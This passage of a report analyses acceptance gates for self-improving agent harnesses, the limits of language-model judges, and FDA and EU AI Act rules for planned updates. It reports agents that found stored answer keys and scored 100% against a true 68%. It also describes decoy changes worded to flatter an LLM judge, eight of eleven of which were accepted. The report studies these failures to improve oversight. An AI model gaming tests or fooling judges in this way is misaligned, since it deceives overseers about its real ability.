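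A change that passes this quality gate must then pass a performance gate. Its accuracy on the current batch of 40 tasks must be at least as high as the incumbent's, and it may lose no more than one task (2.5 points) on each of the two previous batches. The setting used for the first condition allows a tie, although the paper's summary describes the condition as an improvement. *Bad Genius* (2026), which adapted the system for its own experiments, used the same condition.

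This gate is much easier to pass than the one in the theory. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent will pass all three comparisons about 26% of the time if the two disagree on eight tasks in each batch. The gate also compares totals, so a candidate can break five old tasks in a batch and pass by fixing four others. After each pass through the training data, the system chooses among the accepted versions on a separate validation set, which offers some protection against weak versions.

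The table gives accuracy on test tasks, in percent. The first two datasets are Huawei's own and the others are public.

| Dataset | Model | Before | Best competing method | HarnessEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudCoreNetwork-QA | Qwen3.6-27B | 43.4 | 65.3 | 86.9 |
| CloudCoreNetwork-QA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.5 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Wireless-QA | Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| Wireless-QA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.9 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
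| SearchQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.5 | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| OfficeQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.8 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| SpreadsheetBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

Removing the quality gate lowered the CloudCoreNetwork-QA score with Qwen from 86.9% to 80.1%. Removing the comparison with successful attempts lowered it to 57.8%, so better diagnosis contributed much more than the quality gate. Jiang and colleagues did not remove the performance gate, so the experiments don't show whether it protected old tasks.

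*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes RiseHarness, a system developed at Tencent to improve agents that work through a computer's command line. RiseHarness looks for tasks that the same agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, then compares the runs to find ways to improve the harness. A proposed change can go through three stages.

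1. A behaviour check tests whether the change does what its description promises. With the change switched off, the candidate must behave like the incumbent, and with it on, it must show the new behaviour. This stage is optional, and the system skipped it in both of the examples documented in detail.
2. A short screening runs the candidate on tasks related to the change.
3. A full evaluation runs it four times on each of 100 tasks. The candidate replaces the incumbent if the set of runs is complete and its overall pass rate is higher than the baseline's.

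Only the last stage decides adoption, and it has no separate limit on losses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that performance may drop on tasks the incumbent always solved. They report the share of tasks solved in all four runs, but do not use it to accept or reject changes.

On the 100 development tasks, the pass rate rose from 50.25% to 55.50% with GPT-6-sol and from 56.75% to 64.00% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The share of tasks that DeepSeek solved in all four runs rose from 37% to 51%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks not used to develop the changes, GPT-6-sol improved from 78.65% to 81.74%, and DeepSeek improved from 72.19% to 75.28% with the final version. DeepSeek's headline score of 79.49% comes from an earlier version chosen for its score on that benchmark.

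A gate that tests only the development tasks cannot detect a loss on other tasks, and DeepSeek's last accepted change may have caused one. Under that change, the agent is asked to check again before finishing if a value it relies on comes from only one method of reading the data. The system adopted the change because passes on the development tasks rose from 230 to 239 out of 400. A later repeat with the same code gave 256, a larger difference than the gain that had justified adoption. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the pass rate fell from 79.49% to 75.28%, though some of that drop may come from noise or from a difference in how the experimenters repeated runs that had timed out.

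Wang and colleagues did not test the system without its gates either. In their comparisons, removing only the records of what the harness did internally lowered DeepSeek's development score from 64.0% to 57.0%, and removing only the search for ideas in other harnesses lowered it to 58.5%.

### Choosing which old tasks to keep

A limit on losses protects only the tasks that the team retests. HarnessEvolve's performance gate goes back only two batches, so a loss on an older batch can go unnoticed until the validation at the end of the pass. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) requires a larger improvement. A candidate must raise the success rate by at least 10 points on the decisions it is meant to repair, and lose no more than two points on a buffer of other decisions. *CoTrace* (2026) records results for each task but requires only that newly solved tasks outnumber newly broken ones.

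The set of retained tasks also needs updating as the agent changes. When *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) moves an agent to a new subject, it replays tasks that the agent solved in the old one. *EmoHarness* (2026) counts a validation item as retained if any incumbent so far has solved it. This rule also catches gradual decline over a series of updates. But one lucky success permanently marks an item as retained, so even an unchanged agent may appear to have regressed.

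Retesting less often saves money. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) describes a system that applies repairs one after another and runs its separate gate tasks only after a set number of solved tasks. If the agent then does worse than at the last accepted checkpoint, the system undoes every repair made since, so one harmful repair can cause several good ones to be lost.

### A language model as gatekeeper

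HarnessEvolve uses a separate agent as gatekeeper, so the agent that proposes changes cannot approve its own work. But two agents can miss the same errors, especially if they run on the same model. Gao and colleagues, who build coding agents for robots, warn that a critic produced by the same model would confirm its own errors.

Experiments with models as judges support this concern. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model had to choose between an answer revised with user feedback and one revised without it. It preferred the answer revised with feedback 87.7% of the time when it could fix the original fault itself, and 72.2% of the time when it could not. A model is therefore a weaker judge of faults it cannot fix, and these are also where a proposer of similar ability most needs checking.

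Using a different model helps only partly. *Pramana* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same family. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that a panel of different models provides only partial independence, while a test that the proposer cannot write or influence provides real independence.

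*Local-First RSI* (2026) directly compared two gates for agent updates, a fixed program that scored the agent's output and a language model judge about as capable as the model that proposed the changes. The test included 11 decoys, which were changes worded to impress a judge without improving the agent. The program accepted none of them, while the language model judge accepted eight. The judge also failed to select the one real improvement in all three runs. The experiment was small and used only one mid-sized judge, so a stronger model might do better.

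Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, similarly recommends that the LLM judge advise while fixed checks decide. The recommendation follows months of running automatic prompt improvement for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review, during which Wahi catalogued eleven ways the evaluation went wrong. Fixed checks can fail too. In one of Wahi's cases, agents found stored answer keys and scored 100% when their true ability was 68%. A program that only compared answers with the key would have passed them.

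The risk depends on whether the model gate can accept changes by itself or only reject them. The judge in *Local-First RSI* could accept a change by itself, so flattering text was enough to get a useless change adopted. HarnessEvolve's quality gate can only reject, so if it misses a leaked answer, the change must still pass the performance gate. At that gate, the leak could help on the current batch, which contains the failed questions, but it should give no advantage on validation tasks that the proposer has never seen.

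## Medical devices and changes approved in advance

A team that sets its own acceptance criterion can also waive it when a promising candidate falls short. Makers of medical devices in the United States can put their criteria into a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer generally cannot legally sell a device with an update that violates the plan. The FDA did not write its guidance for evolutionary search, but the plans apply to changes in AI-enabled devices however the manufacturer produces them. Evolutionary search also requires someone to set the conditions for accepting a new version before knowing what it will be.

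Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added an exception for changes that follow an authorised plan. The FDA explains how to write such a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Under the current edition, from August 2025, a plan still has three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission. The FDA put final guidance on plans for medical devices in general on the A-list of its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

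The guidance is only advice, and a manufacturer may propose another approach. But once a plan is authorised, departing from it generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", according to the 2024 text. The manufacturer may not sell such a device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These might include retraining a model on new data, accepting images from more types of camera, or improving performance for one group of patients. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

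The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It specifies the parts of the model that may change, the data, the performance measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer has to settle all this before the new version exists.

The protocol separates training data, "tuning" data (a development set) and test data. Developers may not use the test data while building the model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. This is stricter than holding back some patients at random, because a model that has learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner could do well on unseen patients from that hospital and badly elsewhere.

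The manufacturer compares each new version with the original device and the previous version, which guards against a gradual decline over many updates. The tests must also cover abilities that the update might unintentionally affect.

If a new version fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. The FDA allows a new test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, which might include a corrupted data file. This exception could be abused, because a manufacturer that looks for faulty data only after a failure gives weak candidates extra chances to pass.

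The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Two changes can be safe separately but not in combination. For example, a monitor might work well with a less sensitive alarm or with a noisier sensor, but miss emergencies with both.

### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) must not fall below the original's by more than a fixed margin.

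The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the manufacturer tests both versions on 1,000 recorded episodes. Each version detects 900, including 30 that the other misses. The measured difference in sensitivity is zero, with a standard error of √60 / 1,000, or 0.77 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to +1.5 points. The lower end is within the permitted 3-point loss, so the new version passes this part of the test.

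With only 100 episodes and three disagreements in each direction, the interval would run from −4.8 to +4.8 points. Under the FDA's example, the new version would fail for lack of data, although its measured sensitivity was again the same as the original's. A rule that rejected only statistically significant losses would accept the new version in both cases, so a manufacturer could benefit from testing too few patients.

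If the new version also reduces false alarms enough, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and documents the change.

In a second scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but needs a new submission because the plan contains no methods for testing predictions. The planned test might even count a correct early warning as a false alarm, depending on how the protocol classifies alarms that sound before an episode.

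The FDA's other examples draw the line in similar places.

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
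| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung in the same images |

The ventilator case shows that planning a change is not enough to avoid a new submission. The manufacturer had described the retraining in advance but could not use the planned reference standard, the method for deciding the right answer in each case. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. However, a manufacturer does not have to make every change in the plan.

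### What an evolutionary search could do under a plan

A manufacturer could generate thousands of candidates for the patient monitor and discard nearly all of them, because the plan governs what it releases. Candidates that fail the criteria could still serve as parents of later candidates. But the plan limits methods as well as results. If the protocol describes retraining the weights of a fixed network, it doesn't cover a search that redesigns the network, even if the resulting network passes every test. A manufacturer that wanted to use evolutionary search would need to describe it in the protocol.

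The search would have to use the tuning data to choose between candidates and save the test data for the winner. If the winner failed, the manufacturer could search again and test the next winner. The FDA asks how manufacturers will keep repeated use of the same test data from biasing the results, but it sets no limit on the number of attempts. A protocol could include a statistical acceptance rule designed for this reuse.

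The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those updates. In principle, a search could run inside a device that keeps adapting to its hospital, though the FDA acknowledges that such devices are more complex to review. An open-ended search would fit these plans poorly, because it is meant to produce candidates that nobody could have listed beforehand.

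### The cost of excluding surprises

Fixing the criteria before testing stops a manufacturer from choosing them to suit the result. Suppose a candidate fails its planned test and the manufacturer then checks 20 other measures. If the candidate is no better on any of them, and each independently has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The manufacturer could then present that false improvement as a real one.

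Even a real discovery may need different tests. If a monitor predicts instability, doctors may treat patients who are still stable. New tests must then measure how often the predictions are wrong, how far ahead they come and whether acting on them helps, because tests of an alarm for patients who are already unstable can't show this. The FDA believes it could rarely judge such changes in a device's approved uses in advance.

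The objection is that patients have to wait for a useful improvement that already exists. Some manufacturers may decide that a discovery isn't worth the cost of a new submission. The rule may also discourage them from looking for unexpected improvements, since only planned ones can reach the market quickly. This matters more for evolutionary search than for routine retraining, because designers use evolutionary search partly because it can find solutions they did not expect.

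The restriction delays such discoveries but does not ban them. A manufacturer can apply to sell the modified device, to change its plan, or both, and the FDA intends to focus on the parts that have changed most. More thorough testing can also support a wider plan from the start. It is unclear how much the delay harms patients, and the FDA's examples cannot settle this because they are all hypothetical. Requiring a second review of an unexpected ability seems reasonable for a device whose errors can injure people. The argument is much weaker for something like Google's scheduling rule, where a bad choice mainly wastes computing capacity.

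### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices as well as software for uses such as hiring. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and they need a new one after a "substantial modification". CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

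Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording fits a device that adjusts itself in use better than a search that a company runs before releasing a finished version. But the finished version may not need the exception, since the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

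Under either route, the plan does not cover an unforeseen discovery. However, an unplanned change that affects neither compliance nor the intended purpose is not substantial, so it does not need a new assessment.

The two systems differ more in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews every plan before a manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, while medical devices follow the assessment procedure in the EU's device law. Unlike the FDA's protocol, Article 43(4) does not specify how to test a planned change or what to do if it fails.

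Some ordinary updates are therefore hard to classify. In an example from CERRE, a company periodically retrains a hiring tool on the past year's applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by planning for a wider range of changes in the first assessment. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

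The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 43(4) unchanged; the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Under the new dates in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 43 itself has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it, but it has little practical effect until the requirements apply. Most systems already on the market by those dates will come under the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. An update from an evolutionary search could therefore bring an older product under the Act.

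### Monitoring and withdrawing an update

A planned update can pass all its own tests and still make another system worse. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's maker releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. If the update moves some patients into a lower risk class, the third system will use looser thresholds for them. It may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because its maker tested those thresholds with the old risk classes.

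The FDA asks manufacturers whether they need to test an updated device together with the equipment around it. But no manufacturer can test every combination that hospitals use, and tests before release also miss rare harms. Suppose an update causes a dangerous error in one patient in 10,000. A test on 1,000 patients has about a 10% chance of including such a case. If hospitals use the update on 200,000 patients, it will cause the error in about 20 of them.

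The FDA expects manufacturers to keep monitoring safety and performance as they release updates. It asks how they will link harmful events to particular versions, detect declining performance in subgroups of patients, and track wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as reportable adverse events. It can also require a manufacturer to notify the agency or others when a device does not work as intended under its approved change plan.

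Complaints alone would give a distorted picture of how well a patient monitor works. Nurses notice every false alarm, but people may discover a missed emergency only when they review the records. An update that reduced false alarms by missing more emergencies could therefore look like a success. To detect the problem, the manufacturer would have to check a sample of patients for whom no alarm sounded.

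If an update turns out to be harmful, the manufacturer may need to roll it back, returning devices to an earlier version. The FDA asks whether a plan will include criteria for doing this, "if applicable", but does not require them for every device. Setting the criteria beforehand would make it harder to explain away bad results after release. A rollback can also cause problems. In CERRE's hospital, the makers of the other systems might already have adjusted them to the new risk estimates, so restoring the old version would disrupt those systems again.

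European law also allows permission for the whole system to be withdrawn. If an independent certification body finds that a system it certified no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline. A hiring tool that its provider assessed without such a body has no certificate, so action against it would have to come from the authorities that supervise the market.
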